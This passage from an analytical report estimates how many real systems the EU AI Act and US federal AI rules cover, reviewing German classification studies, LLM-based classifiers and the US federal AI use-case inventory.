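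The list also excludes calculators, whatever their use. A lender could describe a hand-written loan formula as a calculator, and the replacement omits the 2024 clause that would have covered the formula despite the exclusion. An analyst would have to decide whether the exclusion depends on what a product is called or on what it does.

### Simple formulas in US federal rules

The White House budget office's 2025 guidance for federal agencies excludes systems whose behaviour depends only on rules that people have defined, as well as robotic process automation, which is software that repeats scripted office tasks. It also specifies that no system is too simple to count as AI. The guidance therefore excludes the hand-made spreadsheet and both rule engines but covers the regression score and the trained spam filter. Federal agencies have a fairly definite answer on whether regression counts as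 AI, while European banks do not.

The US health department went much further in a 2024 anti-discrimination rule, which covers "automated or non-automated" tools that support decisions about patient care in hospitals and other organisations that receive federal health funding. The department deliberately included paper formulas. For years, doctors estimated kidney function with equations that adjusted the result by race, and the adjustment affects a patient in the same way whether the sum is done by computer or by hand.

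The health rule covers none of the four tools because none supports patient care, but it would cover a similar points spreadsheet that ranked patients for treatment. To find the tools the rule covers in a hospital, an analyst would have to start from the hospital's clinical guidelines and forms, because its software list would miss a formula printed on a card at the nurses' station.

### Cut-off dates

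In the EU, it may not matter for years whether the bank's old credit score is AI, because Article 111 of the AI Act exempts existing private systems until their design changes significantly. But the benefits office must comply by August 2030 if its rule engine is AI and high-risk, so the dispute over inference engines directly affects public bodies.

The 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, was signed on 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Besides postponing the duties, it lets more systems qualify as existing ones. The original Article 111 protected high-risk systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026. The amendment replaces this fixed date with the date on which the high-risk rules start to apply. For listed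 uses that is 2 December 2027, which gives providers 16 more months to bring systems to market under the old terms. For products the natural reading is 2 August 2028, two years after the original cut-off. If providers launch 500 high-risk hiring products a year (an invented figure), the extra 16 months add about 670 products to the exempt group.

Analysts should check which cut-off a document uses. The European Commission published its draft guidelines in May 2026, before the amendment became law. It mentions the new start dates in the draft, but in the next paragraph still gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for existing systems. The consultation on the draft was extended from 23 June to 23 July, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

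Article 111 also leaves open what counts as a significant design change. The Act's recitals equate it with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment that new high-risk systems must pass. An old credit-scoring system never had this assessment, so there is no plan to compare the change with. A bank that refits the same formula to newer loans each year has probably not changed the design, while one that replaces the formula with a neural network almost certainly has. Many other changes, such as adding data on customers' rent payments, fall between these two.

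Coverage of existing systems will therefore grow over time, but nobody can yet measure how fast. If one private system in ten undergoes a significant change each year, 59 per cent will still be exempt after five years, compared with 24 per cent if one in four does. An estimate for the EU should state the year it refers to.

Other parts of the Act treat existing systems differently. The prohibitions apply to both old and new systems. Providers of generative AI that was on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start marking its output as artificial. Some of the EU's own large databases, such as the Schengen Information System used by police and border guards, must comply by the end of 2030.

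Colorado's law will apply to consequential decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A formula from 1998 is covered if a lender uses it to refuse a loan in February 2027, whereas a European lender could go on using the same formula under Article 111. In Colorado, an analyst therefore only needs to know whether a tool is still in use. In the EU, the analyst also needs the date on which the tool's type and model first came onto the market, a history of its design changes, and whether its provider intended it for public authorities.

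### Broad and narrow definitions

Supporters of broad definitions worry that companies will relabel or rebuild their products to avoid a rule. A bank could train a machine-learning model, convert it into a twenty-row table of points and put the table in a spreadsheet, and its lending decisions would hardly change. Under the EU guidelines the table would still count as AI in principle, because the bank used machine learning to build it, but an inspector who saw only the spreadsheet could not tell. Under a definition that covers any computation, the bank would not avoid the rule by converting the model.

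The main argument for narrow definitions is that simple tools don't pose many of the dangers that AI laws address. The European Parliament and Council list these dangers as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. A points formula can be biased or inaccurate, but anyone can read it, and it always gives the same answer for the same applicant. Broad definitions also force people to check tools that turn out not to be covered. The European Commission spares the owners of sales dashboards and ordinary databases this work by placing such software outside the definition.

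However, the use test already excludes most harmless tools. A sales dashboard makes no decisions about people, and the spam filter has no high-risk duties in the EU even though it is AI. A narrow technology test mainly removes simple software with serious uses, such as the spreadsheet that ranks applicants and the engine that refuses benefits. A legislature has good reason to leave these out if its concern is opaque or unpredictable models, but not if its concern is unfair decisions. Being rejected for a job by a badly chosen formula harms an applicant as much as being rejected by a neural network.

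The definition also determines where an analyst should look for existing systems. For a narrow definition, a list of an organisation's AI systems is a reasonable start, although it may miss regression models that staff have never called AI. For a definition as broad as Colorado's, the analyst should start with the decisions the law names, such as hiring and lending, and identify the software or formulas that contribute to each.

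## Classifying samples of real systems

Researchers can estimate what share of real systems a law covers by taking a list of systems, known as a sampling frame, and classifying each one under the text of the law. Three studies, all in Germany, have done this for the EU AI Act. Their estimates of the high-risk share were 31, 18 and 25 per cent, above the 5 to 15 per cent that Commission officials inferred in 2021. However, none had a representative sample of AI in use, and the results depend heavily on how each list was compiled.

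### Entries on a public map of AI

*Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (Hauer, Krafft and colleagues, 2023) classified entries from an online map of AI products and projects in Germany. Plattform Lernende Systeme, a forum with funding from the federal research ministry, runs the map, and any company or individual can add an entry. Two of the researchers had told a commission of the German parliament in February 2020 that AI needed regulation, and opponents had replied that any rules would probably go too far. Neither side had figures, so the two researchers and their co-authors later set out to provide some.

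The team received 760 entries in autumn 2019. It first removed 151, mostly because they had no description, presented a company or technique instead of a product, or contained no identifiable AI. Two computer scientists and a legal scholar then classified the rest under the Commission's 2021 draft. They worked independently in batches of 50 and met after each batch to settle disagreements. In these meetings they dropped another 74 entries, nearly all because the description had too little detail, and failed to agree on 21 more, which left 514.

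Of these, 160 were high-risk (31.1 per cent), 39 had only transparency duties (7.6 per cent) and 315 were low-risk. None was prohibited, which is unsurprising, since few people would list a prohibited system on a public map. Hauer and colleagues write in their abstract that the Act would regulate "only about 30%" of the systems, which matches the high-risk share. With the transparency cases included, the regulated share is 38.7 per cent.

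Medical devices make up 98 of the 160 high-risk systems. Without them, the sample would contain 62 high-risk systems out of 416, or 14.9 per cent, a figure that does not appear in the paper. The high-risk share therefore depends largely on how many medical projects happened to register. Only 25 systems were high-risk because of a listed use, including six in employment and one in the category that covers credit scoring and public benefits. These counts are weak evidence of how many employers and lenders use such software, because people who add entries to a map of AI projects are unlikely to include a bank's old scoring formula. Public authorities did not systematically report their systems either.

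The study is most informative about how hard classification is. All three reviewers initially chose the same class for 311 of the 514 entries, or 60.5 per cent. Random choices in the same proportions would have produced 26 per cent agreement. The study describes the agreement as very high, given that nobody had written the descriptions with the AI Act in mind. But it is only 47 per cent of the possible improvement over chance, by a calculation from the study's figures. The 514 entries also exclude those on which the reviewers never agreed.

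Neither the agreement rate nor the number of "not sure" answers changed significantly as the reviewers gained experience. The computer scientists struggled with the Act's references to other laws, while the legal scholar struggled to understand specialised applications. At least one reviewer was unsure about each of 139 entries, but all three were unsure about only three entries, so their knowledge was complementary. A team of only lawyers or only engineers would probably have left many more cases unresolved.

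Eight of the 21 unresolved cases depended on the meaning of "safety component". One was a hearing aid that uses AI to reduce noise. If the AI fails, the wearer may hear very badly, but the reviewers could not tell whether reducing noise is a safety function or just what the product does. Another was software that maps sea ice for ships but may not be part of any ship. Six other cases concerned only transparency duties, so at most 15 of the 21 could be high-risk. Including all 21 in the total gives a high-risk share between 29.9 and 32.7 per cent.

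The 225 entries that the team removed earlier could matter more, since they were 30 per cent of the original list. Some were rightly removed because they were duplicates or not AI. Others were real systems with poor descriptions, and nobody knows what share of those was high-risk.

### Examples from ten business functions

*AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (appliedAI, 2023) used a quite different sampling frame. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, classified 106 systems from its own library of examples. It had compiled the library from public sources to illustrate what companies can do with AI, choosing 8 to 14 examples for each of ten business functions, such as marketing, purchasing and human resources.

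For each system, the team asked whether it was AI under the Act, whether it was within the Act's scope, whether it was prohibited, and whether it was high-risk. Because the Act was still under negotiation, the team considered the positions of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council. It classified 19 systems (18 per cent) as high-risk and 44 (42 per cent) as low-risk, and thought one might be prohibited. It could not decide whether the other 42 (40 per cent) were high-risk, so the high-risk share is between 18 and 58 per cent.

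The lower figure depends on how many examples the library has for each function. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk, compared with none of the 14 in marketing and sales. Those nine made up almost half of the high-risk systems in the study. If the library had contained twenty human resources systems with the same proportion of high-risk ones, the overall high-risk share would have been 24 per cent instead of 18. A company's software could have a very different mix of functions from the library's.

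The upper figure reflects uncertainty about the law. For example, banks are legally required to look for signs of money laundering. The team could not tell whether a bank that uses AI for this is acting on behalf of a law enforcement authority, which would put the system on the high-risk list. Questions like this probably explain why seven of the ten accounting and finance systems remained unclear. In logistics and production, the team had difficulty classifying predictive maintenance systems, which monitor a machine without being part of it and may or may not be safety components.

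appliedAI reports that, judging by its discussions with the EU institutions, most of the unclear cases could end up as low-risk. It also expects companies in doubt to treat a system as high-risk. Both could be true. Legal coverage might then be close to 18 per cent, while companies pay for compliance on a much larger share.

Unlike the map, the library left out most industry-specific products, including medical ones, which largely explains why appliedAI's share of clear high-risk cases is lower. The *Risk Classification Database* (2024), published by the initiative's non-profit subsidiary, the appliedAI Institute for Europe, includes both samples. It contains 641 systems, almost three in ten of them high-risk. The combined sample is larger but no more representative. The map supplied 535 of the 641 entries, so the combined high-risk share is close to the map's.

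### The 2026 study of German startups

In *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, the appliedAI Institute for Europe applied the final text of the Act to a much larger set of use cases, drawn from its own 2024 list of German AI startups. Companies apply for a place on the list, or venture capital firms and technology companies nominate them. To qualify, a company must have been founded or have turned to AI within the past ten years, and must have at least two full-time staff and a convincing business model.

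Most of these companies develop AI products for others to use, so a hiring tool that one startup sells to 500 employers appears once, and a benefits office that wrote its own software does not appear at all. The institute began with 687 companies and removed 69 that had closed, moved abroad or otherwise become ineligible. That leaves 618, not the 628 in the title. Removing 59 would leave 628, so one of the numbers is probably a mistake.

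The classification had four steps:

1. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with web search read about each startup online and listed its AI use cases. For each one it recorded eight details, including the intended purpose, the sector, the degree of autonomy and the impact on individuals.
2. Five language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and Mistral, each classified every use case. They all had the same prompt, in which the institute's lawyers and AI experts had set out the Act's rules, and they had to justify their answers.
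3. A program chose the label with the most votes. In a tie, it chose the lower risk class.
4. Two human reviewers checked the labels. If either of them disagreed with a label, they discussed the case and could overwrite it.

The institute then counted each startup under its riskiest use case. It found 142 high-risk startups, 147 with transparency duties and 270 with only low-risk uses. It left another 69 unclassified. One of these had a product that analysed batteries, and its website did not show whether the product had a safety function.

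The institute's description is not entirely clear about how much the reviewers checked. One passage mentions a human review of every classification, and another mentions a review of "each of the 600-plus use cases". The pipeline had produced 2,451 use cases, so the second passage would mean that the reviewers checked about one per startup.

### What the reviewers changed

The institute published a confusion matrix, a table that compares the models' labels with the reviewers' final ones. The row and column totals below were added for this report.

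| Reviewers' final class | Models: high-risk | Models: transparency duties | Models: low-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 0 | 0 | 142 |
| Transparency duties | 6 | 140 | 1 | 147 |
| Low-risk | 49 | 2 | 219 | 270 |
| Total | 197 | 142 | 220 | 559 |

The models flagged 197 of the 559 German AI startups as high-risk. The two reviewers kept 142 of these labels and moved the other 55 startups, more than a quarter of those flagged, to a lower class. Their review lowered the estimated high-risk share from 35.2 to 25.4 per cent.

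Reporting each startup by its riskiest use case makes such false alarms more likely. A startup in the study has about four use cases, and one wrong label puts the company in the high-risk group. If the models wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless use cases, and the errors were independent, they would flag 19 per cent of harmless startups with four use cases. In the study, they flagged 49 of the 270 low-risk startups, or 18 per cent.

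The institute calculates an accuracy of 89.6 per cent by treating the reviewers' labels as correct, since the models gave the same label to 501 of the 559 startups. But the reviewers saw the models' label before deciding, and people tend to accept a plausible answer that comes with a page of reasons. On the German map, where reviewers worked independently, any two of them initially agreed on only 68 to 74 per cent of entries. The comparison is rough because those reviewers could also answer "not sure", but it suggests that seeing the label first raised the agreement.

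The zeros in the top row are another sign of this. The models gave a lower label to 362 startups, and the reviewers did not move any of them up to high-risk. Perhaps the models missed nothing, or perhaps the reviewers examined the high-risk labels closely and accepted the others with little scrutiny. If 5 per cent of the 362 were high-risk, the high-risk total would rise from 142 to about 160, or 28.6 per cent of those classified. The institute could have tested this cheaply by having a lawyer classify a hundred of these startups without seeing the labels. It says it chose not to use stronger methods because the study was exploratory.

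The 69 unclassified startups add to the uncertainty. If none of them is high-risk, the share is 142 of 628, or 22.6 per cent. If all of them are, it is 211, or 33.6 per cent. The upper figure is too high, because for at least one startup the only doubt was whether its news-monitoring tool generated text, which would affect its transparency duties but not whether it is high-risk. Both figures assume that the reviewers classified the other 559 correctly.

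### Comparison with the Commission's 5 to 15 per cent

The table sets the three studies side by side. The ranges for the map and the startups are calculated from the published counts.

| Study | Sampling frame | What it counts | Version of the Act | High-risk share | Range with unclear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hauer and colleagues | Self-registered entries on a public map | Products and projects | 2021 draft | 31.1% | 29.9–32.7% |
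| appliedAI | Library of business examples | Systems | Drafts of 2021–2022 | 18% | 18–58% |
| appliedAI Institute for Europe | List of German AI startups | Companies, by riskiest use | Final 2024 text | 25.4% | 22.6–33.6% |

The institute's first finding is that the high-risk share "significantly exceeds" the Commission's assumption, but the Commission's range is a share of applications, not companies.

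Each of the 142 high-risk startups has at least one high-risk use case, but the published figures don't show how many more. So at least 142 of the 2,451 use cases are high-risk, or 5.8 per cent, which is near the bottom of the Commission's range. The study's headline figure is also compatible with a share of 23 per cent, well above the range, which would result if these startups had an average number of use cases and all of those use cases were high-risk.

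If high-risk use cases were scattered at random among startups with an average of 3.9 use cases each, about 7 per cent of use cases would have to be high-risk to make 25.4 per cent of the companies high-risk. The true share is probably higher because startups tend to specialise. A company that makes one diagnostic tool probably makes others, so high-risk uses are clustered. The institute could settle the question by publishing the reviewed classes for all 2,451 use cases, although the number of use cases would still depend partly on whether the search model had listed a product with four features as one use case or four.

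The share of companies is the better figure for some purposes. A ministry that plans to offer legal advice to startups needs to know how many have a high-risk product, and a quarter is a useful, if rough, estimate. But the institute also recommends that the EU revisit the Commission's assumptions about costs, which would require a count of systems.

A comparison also has to allow for changes in what startups build. In this sample, 14 of the 111 generative AI startups (12.6 per cent) were high-risk, compared with 28.6 per cent of the other 448. The share of startups building generative AI rose from about one in five in this sample to nearly one in three in the institute's 2025 survey. If each group's high-risk rate stayed the same, that shift alone would lower the overall high-risk share to about 23 per cent.

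### Exemptions and changes to the text

None of the three studies applied the Article 6(3) exemption for listed uses that pose no significant risk. The exemption was not in the 2021 draft. It existed by the time of the startup study, but the appliedAI Institute for Europe left it out because the Commission had not yet published guidance on it. Some of the 142 startups may therefore not be high-risk.

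The size of the error depends on why the systems are high-risk, because the exemption does not apply to regulated products. On the German map, 135 of the 160 high-risk systems were regulated products. Even if the exemption removed all the others, 26 per cent of the sample would still be high-risk. The exemption could make far more difference to a sample with many hiring tools.

The exemption may cover few systems. According to Data Protection Report (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat the four conditions in Article 6(3) as a complete list and interpret each narrowly, so a provider cannot escape the high-risk class simply by arguing that its system is harmless. The law firm Cuatrecasas adds that the exemption does not apply to a system that is part of a larger one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. For example, a tool that only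 tidies up CVs could lose its exemption if its output goes to a program that ranks them.

The 2026 amendment is another reason to revise the startup figures. The institute finished its work before the amendment became law and expected it to have little effect, because it thought only the dates would change. But legislators also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so some startups the reviewers classified as high-risk under product law could no longer qualify as high-risk.

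The Bavarian digital ministry paid for the startup study through a programme that helps companies comply with the Act. The institute recommended delaying both the high-risk and the transparency duties, and EU legislators postponed the high-risk ones in July 2026. A high share of regulated startups supports the case for delay, which raises the question of whether the methods favoured one. Counting companies by their riskiest use and ignoring the exemptions both raised the figure. But the tie-breaking rule lowered it, and so did the reviewers when they rejected 55 high-risk labels, which people seeking a high figure would be unlikely to do. The institute published its code and prompt, so other researchers can rerun the classification.

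### How well practitioners classify their own systems

All these researchers worked from public descriptions, which were often written as advertising. The people who build or run a system know far more about it, so a government could instead ask them which class it belongs to. The Act relies on providers to classify their own systems. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) studied how practitioners cope with this task. All three researchers work at Siemens, and two also work at the Technical University of Munich.

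The researchers built a web tool that turns the Act into a series of questions. The first questions cover whether the system is within the Act's scope and meets the definition of AI, and later ones cover whether its use is prohibited, falls under product law or appears on the high-risk list. Users could open definitions, worked examples and links to the legal text, or request an expert's contact details. The participants were 78 employees of a global company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven of them each classified one of their own AI projects while the researchers watched, and the other 67 used a revised version on their own.

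Participants in the first group made several kinds of mistake. On the tool's question about prohibited practices, some considered how somebody could misuse their system, although the question was about its intended purpose. Engineers who knew the term "safety component" from machinery law could apply that meaning without noticing that the AI Act defines it differently. Participants who were unsure sometimes picked an answer and carried on. Those whose projects were still in development had particular trouble because they did not yet know what the system would be for.

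Product law was the hardest part, because participants had to know when each of about 20 EU laws requires an outside body to assess a product, and few engineers know all these rules. Of the 67 participants who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with at least one question, and nine of them mentioned the one on product law. Even a correct answer does not always settle which duties apply. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that the Act affects some sectors only indirectly, through changes to their own laws. This matters for products such as vehicles, ships and aircraft, which account for 18 of the systems the German map study counted as high-risk.

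Of the ten observed participants who completed a follow-up questionnaire, half felt confident using the tool without help. In the larger group, people valued having an expert available more than any other form of support, but only 9 per cent clicked to see the contact details. They opened definitions and examples much more often. If a government asks organisations to classify their systems, worked examples are likely to improve the answers more than extracts from the law, which participants found least useful.

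The study gives no error rate, because the researchers recorded confidence and the use of help features but not how many of the 78 systems were classified correctly. The direction of the errors is also uncertain, since imagining misuse puts harmless systems in too high a class and overlooking a product law puts dangerous ones in too low a class. These errors could cancel out in the total and still leave many wrong systems on the list. The participants also had a tutorial and a purpose-built tool, which an office manager filling in a government questionnaire would not have.

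To correct a survey of this kind, an analyst would have to ask experts to reclassify a random sample of the surveyed systems. The sample should include systems that their owners called low-risk, since checking only the declared high-risk systems cannot find high-risk systems that were declared low-risk.

### Language models as classifiers

Language models can classify thousands of descriptions at little cost, but to measure the models' errors, researchers need systems whose classes are already known. Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, had a language model invent 339 such systems, using prompts based on flowcharts of the Act's rules: 70 prohibited, 86 high-risk, 84 with limited risk and 99 with minimal risk. As a demonstration, they tested a small Mistral model that could look up relevant articles of the Act.

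The model found 88 per cent of the high-risk systems, and 82 per cent of those it labelled high-risk were high-risk. It recognised only 29 per cent of the minimal-risk systems, and the published rates suggest that it put most of the rest in the limited-risk class. An analyst counting only high-risk systems can ignore that error, but it would badly distort an estimate of how many systems have transparency duties.

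The 82 per cent figure would not hold for a realistic population. A quarter of the invented systems were high-risk, and the results imply that the model wrongly flagged about 7 per cent of the rest. If 100 of 1,000 real systems were high-risk, the model would correctly flag 88 and wrongly flag about 60 others at the same error rates. The apparent high-risk share would be about 15 per cent instead of 10, and about two in five of the flagged systems would not be high-risk. An analyst who knows both error rates can correct the total but cannot use them to identify which systems were misclassified.

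Real descriptions are also harder to classify than invented ones. The model wrote each scenario to illustrate a given class, with instructions to make some of them clear violations. A startup's website isn't written to illustrate a class, and it often omits the detail that determines which one applies. The scenarios' labels are also open to question. One scenario in the high-risk group is an AI system that manipulates social media content to influence voters, and Davvetas and colleagues acknowledge that it might be prohibited. They also defined limited risk partly by Article 10, whose data requirements apply to high-risk systems.

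Newer models answer questions about the Act well. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested eight AI assistants on 110 such questions, judging the answers against criteria written by experts. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, one with web search and one that retrieved passages from documents, met every criterion on about 89 per cent of the questions. An assistant from early 2025, roughly the same generation as the models in the startup study, did so on 71 per cent. When the researchers added a longer conversation and challenged the first answer, the two GPT-5.5 versions scored 85 and 89 per cent.

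Most of the legal questions used for these scores do not ask for the class of a particular system, but the two with the most failures do concern classification. One asks whether a system that structures or removes duplicate information for a listed use is high-risk, and the other asks the same about a system that detects patterns in decisions. The experts required a clear "no", but the assistants usually answered "not necessarily". They failed 45 of 48 judgements on the first question and 43 of 48 on the second.

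The assistants' answer had some basis, because a system that profiles people cannot be exempt. According to Data Protection Report, the Commission's draft guidelines discuss a system that looks for deviations in a recruiter's decisions as a possible case of profiling. Virgolin and colleagues themselves suggest that these failures may partly reflect the preference of the person who wrote the criteria. A model's measured error rate can therefore include disagreements in which the model is right, especially where the law is unclear and a single expert supplied the answer.

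Another question asked whether the Act fully applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before 2 August 2026. The assistants failed 36 of 48 judgements on it, and they often mentioned systems for public authorities but left out the EU's large databases. The benchmark follows the law as it stood on 1 May 2026, so even a perfect answer would now contain an outdated cut-off. A model working from the same text would classify a hiring tool launched in October 2026 as new, although it counts as an existing system under the amended Act.

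## The US federal inventory of AI uses

US federal agencies must list their AI uses every year, including obscure ones, whereas the German studies relied on lists of products that companies chose to publicise. Agencies must also mark the uses that need extra safeguards as high-impact, and they marked 445 of the 3,611 entries in the 2025 inventory. Many of those 445 are not yet in operation, and the inventory omits whole departments, so 445 is not a reliable estimate of how many existing systems a rule for government AI would cover.

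### What agencies have to report

The inventory requirement began with Executive Order 13960, which the president signed in December 2020. The order (Federal Register, 2020) requires agencies to list their current and planned "non-classified and non-sensitive" uses of AI every year. It covers new tools, existing tools, and AI embedded in larger systems. It exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, independent regulators, national security systems, research and development, and AI inside common commercial products such as word processors.

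Two years later, Congress wrote the duty into law in the *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). The Act directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to require inventories for five years, so the statutory duty will lapse around the start of 2028 unless Congress renews it. The Act keeps the exemptions for defence and intelligence but includes independent regulators. Young's memo as OMB director, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), applied the inventory rules to these regulators. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) lists 50 uses at the Federal Reserve Board and 55 at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

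OMB sets the details of the inventory each year. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a "specific scenario" in which an agency designs, buys or uses AI for its work. Agencies report uses at four stages: pre-deployment, pilot, deployed and retired. An agency that is unsure whether to list a use should include it. Basic and applied research is exempt unless the agency is developing an application for its own use, has agreed to put the AI into operation, or already lets it significantly influence decisions about individuals. Agencies list common commercial software, such as tools that summarise documents, in a separate file unless the use is high-impact.

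Agencies may withhold a use from the public list on legal grounds, but not to avoid embarrassment. The Department of Justice (2025) withheld some information it considered sensitive for law enforcement, and tried to publish partial entries rather than withhold whole ones. OMB (2024) reports that, when it consulted on the 2024 memo, some commenters feared agencies would use the national security exemption to shield law enforcement and immigration tools.

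Outsiders can no longer easily tell how many uses the inventory omits. Young's memo required agencies to publish totals for the uses they did not list individually, including how many affected rights or safety. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (April 2025) replaced that memo. The 2025 reporting instructions require agencies to publish a total only for withheld uses where they have waived a safeguard.

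### From 157 uses to 3,611

Engstrom, Ho, Sharkey and Cuéllar counted 157 AI uses at 64 of 142 federal agencies before any inventory existed, according to *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026). All later counts come from the agencies' own reports. In the table, "flagged" uses are those that agencies classified as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024 or as high-impact in 2025.

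| Count | Agencies with uses | Uses | Flagged uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers, 2020 | 64 | 157 | No such category |
| Inventories for fiscal year 2022, as counted by auditors | 20 | About 1,200 | No such category |
| 2023 public list | 21 | 710 | No such category |
| 2024 public list, December 2024 version | 37 | 1,757 | 227 |
| 2024 public list, January 2025 version | 41 | 2,133 | 351 |
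| 2025 public list | 41 | 3,611 | 445 |

The number of reported AI uses rose by about 70 per cent in 2025, from 2,133 to 3,611. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* compares these totals. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives a rise of 105 per cent because it starts from 1,757, the total in OMB's December 2024 version. Within five weeks, OMB added 376 uses from four agencies missing from that version: Justice (240), Transportation (66), Education (54) and the National Credit Union Administration (16). The 105 per cent figure is too high because it counts these agencies only in 2025.

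The late entries mattered even more for the flagged uses. The Justice Department supplied all 124 of the added flagged uses, more than a third of the revised flagged total. The December list omitted every AI use at the department, which runs the FBI and the federal prisons, so an analyst using that list would have put the flagged share at 13 per cent instead of 16.

Both growth rates measure reporting rather than adoption. NASA reported 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. Its spokeswoman told FedScoop that NASA had made no major change in its AI strategy or use, but had started to include research and development uses after changes in the reporting requirements and feedback on its 2024 list. Without NASA, the total calculated from the published counts grew by 51 per cent. The Energy Department's list also grew, from 79 uses to 340, and the department has also had difficulty deciding which research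 to include. Without either agency, the growth was 40 per cent, and some of that may also come from better reporting.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that NASA and the Commerce Department had the most AI uses of any agencies in fiscal year 2022, so NASA's uses probably did not fall to 18 and then multiply more than twentyfold. The government-wide total also fell, from about 1,200 in 2022 to 710 in 2023, though agencies are unlikely to have abandoned about 500 uses in a year. One possible reason for the drop is that GAO's count included uses that agencies did not release to the public.

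Officials have nevertheless treated the number of entries as a measure of AI use. In *AI in Action*, Martorana (2025), then the federal chief information officer, wrote that agencies had "more than doubled their AI use" since 2023. The inventory had grown from 710 to 1,757 entries, but the number of agencies in it had also risen from 21 to 37.

Many entries in the inventory are not systems already in use. GAO found that only about 200 of the 1,200 uses that agencies reported for 2022 were in operation. The health department (HHS) reported that 104 of its 271 uses in the 2024 inventory were in operation. About 9 per cent of the uses in the 2025 inventory had been retired. Among entries that gave a stage, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60 per cent were in pilot or pre-deployment. If the entries without a stage were similar,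 agencies had fully deployed roughly 1,100 to 1,300 of the 3,611 uses in the 2025 inventory.

Planned uses are also a poor forecast of future ones. Das and colleagues traced 543 uses that were in pre-deployment in 2024. A year later, agencies had deployed 75 of them and retired 128. Counting every planned use as a future system will overstate how many systems the rule would cover.

### Checks on completeness

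Lawrence, Cui and Ho, in a 2022 review at Stanford, looked for the inventories that the executive order required. Roughly half or more of federal agencies had not published one, according to Das and colleagues. Some of these agencies may have had no AI to report, but a missing inventory does not show whether an agency had none or had not looked.

GAO then examined the inventories of 23 large civilian agencies. Three agencies reported no AI uses. Of the other 20, five gave comprehensive information for each use, and 15 gave incomplete or inaccurate data. Some inventories omitted required details, such as a use's stage of development or whether the agency could release it. Two inventories listed uses that the agencies later decided were not AI.

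Most of the problems GAO describes are gaps within existing entries, so they do not show that three-quarters of the inventories were missing systems. The two agencies that listed non-AI software had overstated their totals. To estimate how many uses are missing, auditors would need to search an agency's software and offices independently, then check how many of the AI uses they found were on its list. Neither review did this, so neither provides a factor for correcting the total.

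Agencies were slow to fix the gaps. The Department of Homeland Security gave GAO its 2023 inventory as evidence of improvement, but GAO still found gaps. In a later Stanford study, Das and colleagues report that nearly half of the plans agencies wrote to comply with the 2024 memo did not explain how the agencies would make their inventories comprehensive. According to Brookings, some offices are unsure what to report and in how much detail, and the inventories do not account for AI that the Department of Government Efficiency deployed in 2025.

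### A change of category in 2025

In 2024 agencies had to say whether each use was rights-impacting, safety-impacting, both or neither. The 2025 rules replaced these labels with one category, high-impact. They also created a category for uses of a kind the rules presume to be high-impact but that the agency has decided are not. Researchers can treat this change as a natural experiment and compare how the same agencies classified the same uses before and after it.

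The 2024 and 2025 definitions are similar. The law firm Mintz (2024) quotes the 2024 definition of rights-impacting AI as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect. According to Biometric Update, the 2025 definition of high-impact AI also depends on whether the output is a principal basis for a decision. Brookings still considers the new test different, because the 2024 inventory covered uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. Both readings have some basis. The 2024 memo applied that looser phrase to a list of uses that it presumed to affect rights or safety, so a use could fall into the category through either the list or the definition.

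Das and colleagues traced 1,332 uses from one inventory to the next, of which 272 were rights- or safety-impacting in 2024.

| 2024 classification | High-impact in 2025 | Presumed but not high-impact | Not high-impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights-impacting only | 78 | 14 | 10 | 102 |
| Safety-impacting only | 11 | 2 | 4 | 17 |
| Both | 139 | 0 | 14 | 153 |
| All flagged uses | 228 | 16 | 28 | 272 |

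Agencies kept 84 per cent of the flagged uses in the strictest category, so for most uses the old label predicted the new one. The rate was 91 per cent for uses flagged as affecting both rights and safety, and 76 per cent for those flagged as affecting only rights.

The result shows how consistently agencies classified their uses, not whether they classified them correctly. An agency that wrongly left a use out of the strictest category in both years would count as consistent, while correcting the mistake in the second year would make it inconsistent. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the new wording, because the administration had changed and some systems may have changed too. Agencies had a reason to avoid the high-impact label, because they had until 3 April 2026 to bring high-impact uses into line with minimum safeguards or stop them. FedScoop reports that some agencies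 removed the label around that date.

Among the 1,045 traced uses that agencies had classified as neither rights- nor safety-impacting, 13 became high-impact and 44 became presumed but not high-impact. The 44 are odd because their agencies had not flagged them under the old rules. Perhaps the agencies considered them in 2024 and decided that they did not qualify. If so, the new category shows some decisions that the old inventory did not.

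The number of flagged uses rose from 351 to 445, even though more of the traced uses left the category than entered it. The breakdown below combines OMB's totals with counts by Das and colleagues.

| Step | Uses |
|---|---|
| Rights- or safety-impacting in 2024 | 351 |
| No match found in 2025 | −79 |
| Matched, but no longer in the strictest category | −44 |
| Matched and newly high-impact | +21 |
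| High-impact in 2025 with no match in 2024 | +196 |
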